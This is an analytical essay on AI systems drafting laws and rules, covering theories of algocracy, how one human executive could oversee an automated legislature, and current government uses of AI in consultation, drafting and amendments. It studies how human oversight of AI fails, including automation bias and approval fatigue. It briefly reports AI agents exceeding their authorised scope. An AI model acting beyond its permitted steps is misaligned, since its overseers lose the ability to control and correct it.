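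Sætra can answer that the AI needs only goals, which people supply. Once a city has decided how to weigh journey times against injuries, for example, an AI could probably find the best speed limits. But as with Tagiew's procedure, somebody has to make that decision first. Lechterman points out that many theorists of democracy think this requires public debate, in which people develop their preferences and learn which of them are mere prejudice.

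Hidalgo hopes his trials would start such debates. He would send back a bill with 30% support, 25% opposition and 45% abstentions to be rewritten until enough people supported it, which leaves some room for compromise. In the fully automatic version, though, citizens would have little reason to follow the argument over a bill, because their bots would vote on it anyway.

Innerarity concludes that the fear of AI replacing democracy is unrealistic. He may be right about a takeover by superior machines, but a ruler could do a great deal of harm with inferior ones. The ruler would need only laws that suited him and a legislature unable to refuse them, and a system could provide both even if it was bad at politics in Innerarity's sense.

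### Laws that citizens cannot follow or contest

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that even when laws are excellent, people should be able to take part in making them and to understand the reasons for them. He argues that algorithmic systems make both harder. For example, a tenant who loses her flat under a rule that nobody can explain does not know which part of the reasoning to challenge.

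Sætra would judge an AI lawmaker by its results, as politicians already judge economists whose models they cannot follow. Danaher anticipated this reply and doesn't think a fault in present government is a reason to accept a worse form of it. Sætra says he claims only that AI might improve on the present system. He is less convincing when he argues that a system with nothing hidden is transparent by definition. The state could publish every number inside a large neural network, and a tenant affected by one of its laws would still have no reasoning to dispute.

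Judging by results also requires honest measurement. In the authoritarian scenario, the executive would both choose the goals and run the statistical office, so the officials who made evictions easier might also be the ones telling tenants that evictions had fallen.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* gives a different reply to Danaher. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties to the public. This argument could excuse an opaque system that harmed nobody. It does less to defend a system under one executive, because people who cannot see how a law was made will struggle to show that it violated their rights.

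One remedy is to have people check the machine's decisions. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* describes a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources to maximise employment. Clerks were supposed to review the recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. The recommendations may have been good, but the figure gives little reason to expect that a person at the end of the process would stop a bad law. Gudiño-Rosero wants human control to extend beyond final approval to how developers build the systems and how institutions use the results. If twins of individual citizens prove too hard to govern safely, he would instead model elected representatives from their public records and use the models only to support decisions.

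### Dismissing those who rule

Elections partly make up for what voters don't understand. Voters can remove a government because their lives have got worse, without having to follow its policies or prove that anybody broke a rule. Representatives compete for approval, which, as Lechterman notes, makes them in principle accountable to all their constituents equally. Voters can't hold an AI system accountable in this way, because it doesn't hold an elected seat.

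Sætra suggests that either the producers of the AI or the council that oversees it should answer for its decisions. If the producers were legally liable, victims of a bad law might get some compensation, but voters cannot replace a company at the next election, and the government may be its largest customer. A council would be more accountable if voters could dismiss its members. Under a human executive, voters could still dismiss the head of government as long as elections stayed fair, but an automated legislature would also write the electoral law.

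Lechterman argues that if democracy is valuable only because it produces good results, people would be morally obliged to hand power to a machine that reliably produced better ones. Other philosophers value democracy because equal political power expresses that people are moral equals. Lechterman doubts that even this view rules out government by machine. A dictator lives among his subjects and enjoys privileges, whereas a program has no social position and so is nobody's social superior. This reply works only if no person controls the program. If a president sets its aims, citizens have a human superior, and the argument from equality applies to him in full.

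Some philosophers also hold that people want to see the laws they live under as their own work, and would feel alienated from a world arranged by AI, however well it served their interests. Lechterman leaves open how much this matters. He thinks many people might accept the loss in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

### AI candidates and public opinion

Lechterman sketches three possible futures for AI politicians. Chatbots might run for office against humans, personal AI agents might replace representatives, or an algocracy might remove humans from politics altogether. He would rather use AI to help people deliberate, as the Habermas Machine did when it mediated debates on divisive topics and helped trial groups reach consensus. None of the three futures is quite the feared scenario, in which the system might look like an algocracy to most citizens but a human would control the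 AI.

Chatbots have already been put forward as politicians. In 2017 one named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and Nick Gerritsen created SAM, a "virtual politician", in New Zealand. Denmark's Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot, followed in 2022, and Japan has had a similar initiative. None had won an election when Lechterman wrote his chapter. He thinks chatbots are poorly suited to the job because politicians must bargain with colleagues, supervise staff and take responsibility as well as answer questions. The Loop, a political science blog, observes that advocates present chatbots as free of selfish interests and as champions of "the people", which is a populist idea. A ruler could make the same claim about an automated legislature.

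The public seems more open to the idea than this record suggests, although much depends on the question. IE University ran both the 2019 and 2021 polls mentioned earlier. In the 2021 poll, which also covered countries outside Europe, 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans and 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Lechterman gives a figure of 31% for Britain. The 2021 results are hard to interpret because "at least some" covers both people who would give AI a few seats and people who would abolish the chamber.

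The question, as reported, also left out who would control the AI. Respondents who pictured an incorruptible expert might have answered differently if they had been told that the prime minister would set its goals. Hidalgo describes a similar problem with TED's Twitter poll on a short version of his idea, in which 47% were in favour and 53% against. He says many people thought the system would choose a politician for them, and that TED's followers already lean towards technology.

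All these polls predate ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022, and opinion may have moved in either direction since they were taken. *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), Interaksyon's reprint of Lechterman's article, still relied on the 2021 survey as evidence of public support. *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?* (Nasi, 2025) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans felt more worried than excited about AI and 10% felt the opposite, but that survey asked about AI in general, not its use in government.

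## What a single human executive could check

In the feared scenario, no human sits in the chamber and voters cannot dismiss the software, so the head of the executive is the only human safeguard left. How well that person could check the software depends on their powers over it and on whether they have the time and attention to use them.

### Five kinds of control

"Human oversight" can mean quite different powers. The strongest is setting the goals, because a leader who chooses the objective weights can shape every law without reading a single bill. Seeing the alternatives is weaker but still useful. If the system shows him the twenty best drafts of a water law and who would lose under each, he can tell what would be lost by choosing the one it recommends. If he can also amend, he can rewrite a clause he dislikes, but the change may invalidate the forecasts for the rest of the law, and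 he would probably have to ask the system whether it does.

An executive with a full veto can block a measure and keep the old law. But *Veto Power*, a chapter on veto theory, notes that presidents in European republics can typically only delay a law briefly and ask parliament to reconsider it. That power would do very little against an AI parliament, which could reconsider and return the same text within a second.

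A leader's power to switch the system off might be a reliable safeguard in the first month, but less so once the country depends on the system. Suppose that after five years it has rewritten the tax code, the irrigation rules and the rent law, and adjusts all of them weekly. Switching it off would freeze those laws, with no chamber to write new ones and few officials who remembered how. A leader might keep a bad system running because he feared what would follow, or switch off a good one because it passed a law that bound him.

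### What a veto leaves to the system

Suppose the present law does not cut farms' water in a drought, the leader thinks a 10% cut would be right, and the system's weights favour 30%. He can only sign or refuse the one text the system offers. If he judges a law by its distance from 10%, he will refuse a 30% cut but sign a 19% cut, because 19% is nine points from what he wants and the present law is ten. The system can arrive at 19% without any intent to manipulate him. If it drops the drafts it predicts he will refuse and ranks the rest by its weights, 19% ranks first because it is the largest whole-number cut he would sign. If he could amend the text, he would change the cut to 10%.

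The executive's veto is less useful when the existing law is worse. If the old rule had lapsed and the reservoir was emptying, he would sign almost anything. This problem arises when somebody else set the weights, or when he gave engineers general aims to turn into numbers, but not when he set the weights himself and set them well.

A whole chamber can do even worse against whoever controls the agenda. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, fitting each to the policy left in place by earlier votes. Even though the voters understand the game and the setter cannot commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome regardless of the initial policy, under conditions that cover disputes over how to divide benefits. The model concerns a group of voters, whereas a single leader with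 settled preferences can at least reject any law he likes less than the existing one, provided he understands what he is signing.

A leader's veto can also affect bills he never refuses. *Veto Power and Legislation* (McCarty and Poole, 1995) quotes Herman Finer's remark that the veto tends to become a bargaining tool, with promoters of bills making early concessions to avoid it. An AI system that learned from refusals might likewise offer the 10% cut after two or three vetoes. But it would be learning what the leader signs, which could depend as much on a reassuring summary as on the law itself.

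### The reading load

To veto or amend measures sensibly, the leader has to know what they contain. Suppose the system produces 1,000 measures a year, including regulations, with an average length of 40 pages. At two minutes a page, each measure takes 80 minutes to read, and the year's output takes about 1,333 hours. A leader who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks has 1,840 working hours, so reading would fill most of them. If the system produced ten times as much, reading it all would take about 13,300 hours, more than the 8,760 hours in a year. These figures are invented, but software can easily increase its output beyond what one person has time to read.

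The leader could read faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes how the Superior Court of Los Angeles handles debt cases in which the plaintiff asks to win by default, usually because the debtor has not responded. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, which averages some 55 pages, and have to verify more than a dozen requirements. At that pace, the leader could get through 10,000 measures in 667 hours. But when the researchers audited 188 cases that the court had approved, they found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. AI played no part in these mistakes, which happened because the attorneys had too many files.

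The leader could instead read only some of the measures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy, in which people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's to bring both to 76% reliability. These figures don't come from law-making, but if the lower one applied there, the leader would still have to read 2,960 of the 10,000 measures. That would take nearly 4,000 hours, and 76% reliability would be a poor standard for a country's laws.

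### Staff, or a second machine

One person could not do 13,300 hours of reading in a year, but eight full-time readers could, and any government can afford them. But a leader with a staff is checking their memos more than the laws. If they pass him one measure in twenty, he still has 500 to read, which takes 667 hours, and he signs the other 9,500 relying on their judgment. They decide what counts as controversial, and if he can dismiss them at will, they will soon learn which warnings he dislikes. The office would also have to grow with the system's output, and the people who draft bills for the US Congress are already overloaded at the pace of a human legislature.

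A second AI could easily keep up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model checked AI-written drafts based on company accounts. Researchers had planted errors in some of the drafts, and the reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The reviewer improved because it could compare the draft with records outside it. The exact percentages matter less, since the researchers tested one model on 25 defective drafts at each number of lookups.

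A second AI checking a water law would similarly need reservoir readings and farm accounts from a source other than the first system. If the ministry that ran the first system supplied them, the second could test only whether the law fit the ministry's own data. The leader would also depend on the second system's makers. If the same company had built both systems, the two might share the same faults.

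AI can instead help a person do the checking. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that compares a court file with seven legal requirements and cites the passages it relies on. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. A leader's staff could use something similar to look for conflicts with existing law. But statute and procedure had laid down the requirements the court needed to check, while no statute lists what makes a new law acceptable. The researchers also leave open the problem of lock-in, where relying on complex software makes it harder for a court to change its own rules.

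### How well people oversee machines

Governments have long used human review as a safeguard against unreliable software. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and the manuals of controversial risk-scoring tools. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasized that officials kept their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green argued that these policies were flawed because most research suggested that people could not provide the oversight required, and because the promise of human review made bad systems look safe to adopt.

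Some of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite error, overriding advice to release defendants and so raising detention rates. Neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the machine's output eliminated automation bias. This is a bad sign for a provision of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that calls for overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on a system.

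Green also explains that this oversight is hard because governments usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. A leader checking an AI parliament would face this problem with every forecast behind every law. Green does report at least one exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania whose workers overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He was writing before ChatGPT, mostly about officials who decide individual cases, so his findings are a reason for concern about an AI parliament but don't measure how well a leader could check one.

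Recent experiments with AI assistants suggest the same thing. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the assistant got 71.0% right on the puzzles where it was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it about half the time, and when they did and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. People with the assistant also rated their confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for those working alone.

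In another of their experiments, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they consulted, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. A head of government also has strong reasons to get laws right, but he would not get immediate feedback. The effects of a new rent law, for example, may take years to appear, and people will then argue about what caused them. Participants who trusted AI more also followed more of its bad advice. A leader who had chosen to automate his legislature would presumably be keen to use AI, and Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that the risk is greatest when the people keenest to use AI are also the least likely to question it.

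Officers in training were better at resisting wrong AI advice in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers asked 236 cadets at the US military academy whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, showed them advice from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for a group of young people with some university education, surveyed in 2022. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 45% of trials, so a suspicious leader might also reject many good laws.

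The cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Green lists this among the promising ways to improve human review, but identifying aircraft and solving puzzles are too different for the comparison to show that committing first explains the gap. A leader could do the same by writing down what he wanted from a water law before he saw the draft, but he could hardly do that a thousand times a year.

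Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not, and all four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. A head of government is an expert in politics but not in most of the subjects the laws would cover. Effort matters too. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI when doing so took extra work. Correcting a law could likewise take much more work than signing it, perhaps a week instead of a moment.

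Work by AI agents is even harder to check, because a reviewer may have to judge a long chain of steps as well as the final text. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's record of its work. A new display that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Having many measures to review makes this worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify "approval fatigue", in which people who get used to confirmation prompts start approving without looking, as a core weakness of human oversight. At 10,000 measures a year, the leader would face about 40 every working day.

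### Two opposite failures

This research mostly treats the overseer as the person who protects everyone else from the machine's mistakes, but citizens under an automated legislature might also need protection from the overseer.

A leader who signs laws he does not understand has the title of lawmaker but little of the power. Most of it passes to the system and to the people who chose its data, turned general aims into weights and keep it running. Tagiew expects that only a small group will be competent to do this work. Nobody elected them, and they may not know how much they are deciding. The leader's signature also makes it less clear who is to blame for mistakes. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the vendors blamed the officers who had used the system, although the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.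 In the scenario, the overseer outranks everybody, so he could instead blame the machine, even after praising its objectivity.

The opposite kind of leader reads closely, sets the weights carefully and sends back any draft that doesn't match his intentions. He would do well in every experiment described above. But he would be catching departures from his own wishes, and if he wanted to ruin the opposition's farmers, he would make sure that the law did so. Nobody independent would check him. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm publicly and win democratic approval before they use it. A state that has automated its legislature may have no elected body left that could refuse approval.

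Clearer summaries, better training and a competent staff would make the leader less likely to sign things he doesn't understand, but would also make him more effective if he is the authoritarian threat. Taking control away from him would leave more of it with the engineers, unless another institution took it over.

A leader who steers the system also has to assume that it obeys him. Reports in 2026 of AI agents exceeding their authorised scope make this assumption unsafe, since a system could pursue his goals through steps he never permitted. He might not discover this by inspecting its finished laws. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors from their outputs alone and need to supervise the agents while they work.

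In practice the two failures would probably occur together. A leader with a few hours a week for legislation would spend them carefully choosing the rules that affect opposition voters, such as the electoral law, the laws on the police and the weights for the regions that vote against him. He would sign the fishing quotas unread, so fishermen might live under rules that no human had chosen.

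## How elected governments already use AI to write laws and rules

Elected governments already use AI at most stages of making a law, though no head of government yet faces 10,000 machine-written measures a year. AI sorts the public's comments, drafts and checks bills, and groups amendments. In the cases reported so far, people still make the final decision, but they have not always known that a machine wrote the text they were considering.

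### Consultation

Before the British government changes a law, it often publishes its ideas and asks the public to comment. It has built a tool called Consult to help officials read the responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record, *Consult*, describes software that extracts topics from the responses and displays them on dashboards for policy makers. In its first live use, a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, the tool produced nearly the same results as an expert review, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*.

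Consult handled a much bigger job in 2025, when the Independent Water Commission reviewed how England and Wales regulate water companies. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts checked the results in 22 hours. It says the tool helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

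Nobody can check 50,000 responses one by one in 22 hours, because that would leave about 1.6 seconds for each. Reviewers take a median of 23 seconds per response, according to DSIT's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, so 22 hours would cover about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total. The Independent Water Commission (2025) says its evaluation compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. Sampling is a sensible way to test a sorting program because it should reveal common mistakes, but it could easily miss an argument that only five people made. In a consultation on water, those five might be the engineers who know that a particular dam is cracking.

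The government also reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because it had two chances to find a match. A program that copied one of the two groups at random would have scored 100%. The F1 score, a fairer measure, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a reader finds more of the themes that are present and adds fewer that are absent. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. On the government's own evaluation, the tool sorts about as well as a practised person, and perhaps slightly better.

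The Commission's figures also show that software processed much of what the public wrote, while people read much of what organisations sent. Of the 50,114 responses, 48,345 came through four campaigns run by pressure groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The Commission merged the answers from the two largest campaigns into its main analysis wherever the questions matched, and considered the other two, with 4,146 responses between them, separately. Many water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent long submissions in their own format, and policy experts read each of these individually. This was reasonable, since the long submissions held a lot of extra material and did not fit the questionnaire. But if the tool makes mistakes, most of them will affect individual citizens.

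Campaigns that collect thousands of similar replies are an old problem, and AI could make it worse. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, quotes Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, who thinks analysing responses is easier than stopping people from gaming the process. Someone in Britain has already released an AI tool for objecting to planning applications. A group with such a tool could send 50,000 different letters, and a sorting program would report their shared objection as a popular theme. Schmitz suggests letting each citizen say only one thing, which would presumably require checking people's identities. Ruth Fox, the director of the Hansard Society, wants officials to disclose when and how they use AI, and to check for themselves that the themes are accurate.

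Consult is still a pilot, and in September 2026 its team was not taking on new consultations. It has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*, and the government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027. Ministers decide what to do about the themes, and where a change needs an Act, Parliament votes on the bill. But the dashboard belongs to the executive, so a member of parliament who suspects that the dashboard omits or obscures an objection would have to check the original responses to prove it.

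### Drafting

Legislators and their staff have started using chatbots mostly on their own initiative. In 2023, California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT supporting Congress's attention to AI. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Lieu called it the first federal legislation written by AI. By the end of 2024, according to Schneier on Security, 20% of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI and another 40% were considering it.

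Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, is one of the heavier users of AI. Vermont's legislators have no paid staff, so she has language models summarise long bills, suggest changes to particular clauses and compare the laws of other states. One such comparison led her to a Californian law on the data a state holds about its citizens, then to a campaign group that knew the subject, and finally to a bill of her own. She asks another person to review her proposals, but doesn't know how many of her colleagues do the same. She also worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a legislator building a case for a bill may get support for it even if the facts don't justify it.

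The law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that interns aged about 20 write a lot of legislation, and that AI might do better than some of them. Senior staff vet interns' drafts and could vet a chatbot's too. But this works only if someone has the time and skill to vet the drafts, which is in doubt in the US House of Representatives.

The US House employs a team of lawyers, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, to turn members' ideas into legal text. On 17 August 2026 Politico reported that the office was under strain, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who work or have worked with it. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) repeats Politico's main claim, that the office spends more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation than it would need to draft it from scratch. This is the impression of one unnamed person who has advised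 the office on the technology, and nobody has published measurements to back it. Four congressional staffers also told Politico that using AI to draft bills was becoming routine.

The errors the officials described make the claim plausible. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* reports examples from Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024. One is that a chatbot can't determine whether a sum should be a tax credit, deduction, exclusion or grant. For someone taxed at 22%, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 and a $1,000 deduction is worth $220. A human drafter who was unsure would ask the member which one she meant, whereas a chatbot may pick one and produce a clause that looks finished. Other drafts cite earlier statutes wrongly, or define "state" as the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a federal programme.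 To find such mistakes, a lawyer has to work out what the member wanted, which is most of the work of drafting, and then compare the text with it.

The member's staff may be unable to help. According to Engadget, staffers who draft with AI no longer have to learn the subject as deeply and know less about what their bills are meant to do. When an intern wrote a bill without AI, even if the draft was poor, at least one person on staff had spent time thinking about the problem.

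AI seems to have added to the office's already excessive workload, but it is hard to say by how much. The office's head told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025) that requests for legislation in the first 60 days of the new Congress had risen by 72% compared with the same period two years earlier, from 3,271 to 5,623. He did not attribute the rise to AI. The number of bills introduced had already grown from 6,536 in the Congress of 2015–2016 to 9,709 in that of 2021–2022, which ended about a month after ChatGPT appeared. The office has hired more lawyers to cope, but its lawyers' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025.

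One of Burke's remedies was the office's first "formatting only" track, which lets anyone with a finished text have it laid out as a bill without legal review. This frees the lawyers to help members who want advice. The track matters more now than when he introduced it because it also lets a chatbot's draft reach the House looking like any other bill, without a lawyer having read it. Priestley told McQue of a similar fear, that a lobbyist could hand a committee chair an AI-written amendment that bypasses the legislature's lawyers and becomes law without any of them reading it. She knew of no case where this had happened.

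### Summaries and checks

Most members read a summary of a bill before they read the bill, and many read nothing else. In 2025 the office that drafts New Zealand's laws, the Parliamentary Counsel Office, tested whether AI could write first drafts of explanatory notes, which set out what each clause of a bill does. Stokel-Walker describes the test as a proof of concept, tied to concerns about over-reliance and about keeping control of the country's data. Although explanatory notes do not change the law, a member who relies on a mistaken one can vote for something she opposes, even when the bill is worded exactly as its human drafters intended.

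The Congressional Research Service, which supplies the US Congress with analysis, tried using AI to write bill summaries because it had a backlog. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that $1.6 million would help the service hire specialists and obtain a confidential model suited to the work. She was asking for money, and the service's standards may be unusually strict, so we can't infer from the low success rate how other models would do. The service did test the output before relying on it.

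Narrower tools have done better. The House's Comparative Print Suite, a set of applications, shows how a bill would change existing law. According to Engadget, the software returns an error instead of inventing an answer when it can't determine where a change belongs. Engadget attributes the suite to a working group in the drafting office, but the Clerk of the House reports that the Clerk's staff lead the project in partnership with that office.

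In Estonia, a member of the public used AI to build a program that looks for mistakes in legislation. It flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has encouraged parliament to consider using such tools. The program was useful partly because a lawyer could easily check its finding by reading the clause it flagged. Checking that a 40-page draft from a chatbot contains no such flaw would take longer.

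### Amendments

Chambers can receive more amendments than their members can discuss. House members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the 1,008-page annual defence bill for 2025, and the chamber agreed to 338. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibustering, in which opponents file masses of trivial changes to delay a vote. Staff then compare the proposals in each group, which Stokel-Walker says is far quicker than sorting them by hand.

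Suppose 400 amendments to a rent bill each move a deadline by one more day. A program can group them and save the staff a week. But it may also group two amendments that are almost identical except that a landlord "may" evict under one and "may not" under the other, so somebody still has to read them. Flagging amendments as filibustering needs more care, because delay is sometimes the only power a small party has, and its 400 amendments may include three that it cares about. The chamber loses little if staff only use the flag to decide where to look. If the presiding officer rejected whatever the software flagged, the software would determine which objections the majority had to answer.

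Other parliaments use AI in much the same way. The Italian Chamber of Deputies backs GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is expanding Ulysses, a program that analyses and classifies legislative material, by adding an internal chat service and making it easier for staff to use outside models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. Schneier on Security reports that the French government produced a model to help Parliament consider amendments. Many amendments would change the government's own bills, so a parliament that uses such a model has to trust the government's software to handle challenges to the government's proposals.

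The European Parliament is building its own AI system, the EPGenAI Hub, which runs on the Parliament's internal infrastructure and is meant for confidential material (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). Members can still use commercial chatbots for less sensitive work, which has caused problems. Officials report a surge of AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist.

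In November 2026 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members against relying too heavily on AI. Politico reported her speech, and the Italian news agency AGI recounted that report in *Metsola mette in guardia gli eurodeputati* (2026). Metsola said that drafting an amendment with AI is no substitute for a constructive discussion with a colleague, and that legal research with AI cannot replace the judgment needed for a hard decision. She also said that elected members remain responsible however much AI a parliament uses.

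Her point about colleagues describes how amendments work. A member who wants a change usually needs votes from other parties. The member shows a colleague the text, learns that his party can't accept the second line, and offers a different one, so the amendment has support before it reaches the committee. A chatbot can produce a better-worded amendment in a minute, but that amendment may have no support at all. If every member uses a chatbot this way, the committee gets thousands of polished amendments, few of which have support from other parties.

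The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, gave an example of the extra work such texts create. A member asked ChatGPT for legal advice and received a wrong answer, and the Parliament's lawyers spent two days proving that it was wrong. Chiocchetti wants new guidelines under which people would disclose their use of AI, keep sensitive material out of public tools and check everything before passing it on. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but elected members do not have to do so for their speeches or amendments. Kitson notes that binding rules for members may require a change to the Parliament's Rules of Procedure.

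Chiocchetti also wants AI to help manage the thousands of amendments, although he insists that members themselves must draft and examine the laws. The Parliament would then be using AI to handle a volume of amendments that AI has helped to create. The House drafting office is in the same position, and it is also looking to AI to save time. In both places, software can now produce legal text with almost no effort, but lawyers still need hours to check it. An opposition party could exploit this difference to paralyse a chamber, and a government could then use the paralysis as a reason to legislate without the chamber.

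### A vote in Porto Alegre

Members can also pass an AI-written text without knowing it. According to Schneier on Security, the first law written entirely by AI was passed in Brazil in 2023. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the southern city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance that would stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged to his 35 colleagues without telling them where it came from. They approved it unanimously in October. It took effect on 23 November, and he revealed its origin a few days later.

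When the council voted, Rosário was the only member who knew that AI had written his proposal. He told the Associated Press that the council would never have voted on it if he had said so earlier. The council's president at first called the case a dangerous precedent but later softened his view.

A busy councillor decides how closely to read a proposal partly by judging who brings it. A colleague's name suggests that somebody has considered what each clause would do, which was false in this case. Rosário kept quiet about how the ordinance was written because he expected the other councillors to care. One can still argue that nothing went wrong, since the ordinance on water meters was short enough to read properly, and the councillors had the whole text, could have amended it, and agreed with what it did. Legislators also seldom ask who wrote a first draft, and lobbyists have long supplied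 drafts under members' names. The deception did the city no harm because the ordinance was harmless, but the same deception could do great harm with a tax code of several hundred pages.

### Rules that need no vote

The Porto Alegre text at least had to pass a vote, but much of what the executive writes does not. Acts that delegate the power to make rules rarely specify who must draft them, so an agency can instruct its staff to have a program write first drafts instead of its lawyers, without asking the legislature. McQue found no regulations that restrict the use of AI in writing laws or require a human to draft them.

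A US federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them and publishes a final version with its reasons. Congress doesn't vote at any of these steps. It can overturn the rule afterwards by a joint resolution, but the president can veto that. Britain's negative procedure similarly lets a statutory instrument stand unless Parliament objects. In both countries the legislature reviews only the finished text, if it reviews the rule at all, and the executive is free to automate every earlier step.

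Virginia has gone furthest in public. In July 2025, as part of a drive to cut regulation by a third, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. McQue reports that the software scans regulations and guidance for ways to streamline them. Vulcan says its platform combines laws, regulations and court decisions from every level of American government and can draft legal text with citations. The company also says the US Department of Education uses its software. A political group in South Carolina says it has talked to Vulcan about rewriting that state's regulations.

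The target of a third works like an objective weight. Suppose an agency has two rules of equal length, one that makes hairdressers file a form nobody reads and one that makes nursing homes keep enough staff on duty at night. Cutting either rule counts equally toward a target measured by the amount of regulation. Officials can see the difference and keep the nursing home rule, but this will be harder if they are short of the target in the last month and the software has listed that rule as a candidate for removal.

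Youngkin's term ended in January 2026, and his successor can keep, change or revoke the order. McQue gives the target but doesn't say how much the agencies have cut with Vulcan's help, so it is unclear how well the software works. The order does show that one elected official can bring AI into rule-making across a whole state.

ProPublica reported that the federal Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to help write its rules. Stokel-Walker, summarising the report in a February 2026 article, writes that the aim was to speed up deregulation. According to Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the department, the work included drafting the supporting text for rules. The article does not name any rule that Gemini had drafted.

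The supporting text matters because it explains why the agency chose one option over another, and a court reads it when somebody sues. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency skips required procedures. He was shocked by how casually officials acknowledged using AI. The threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to be careful, and it is probably the strongest check on the transport plan. But a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any rule. If officials pick the rule first and use Gemini to write the reasons later, the judge will be reviewing reasons that played no part in the decision. Courts also review a rule only after it is issued, and only if someone with a lawyer challenges it.

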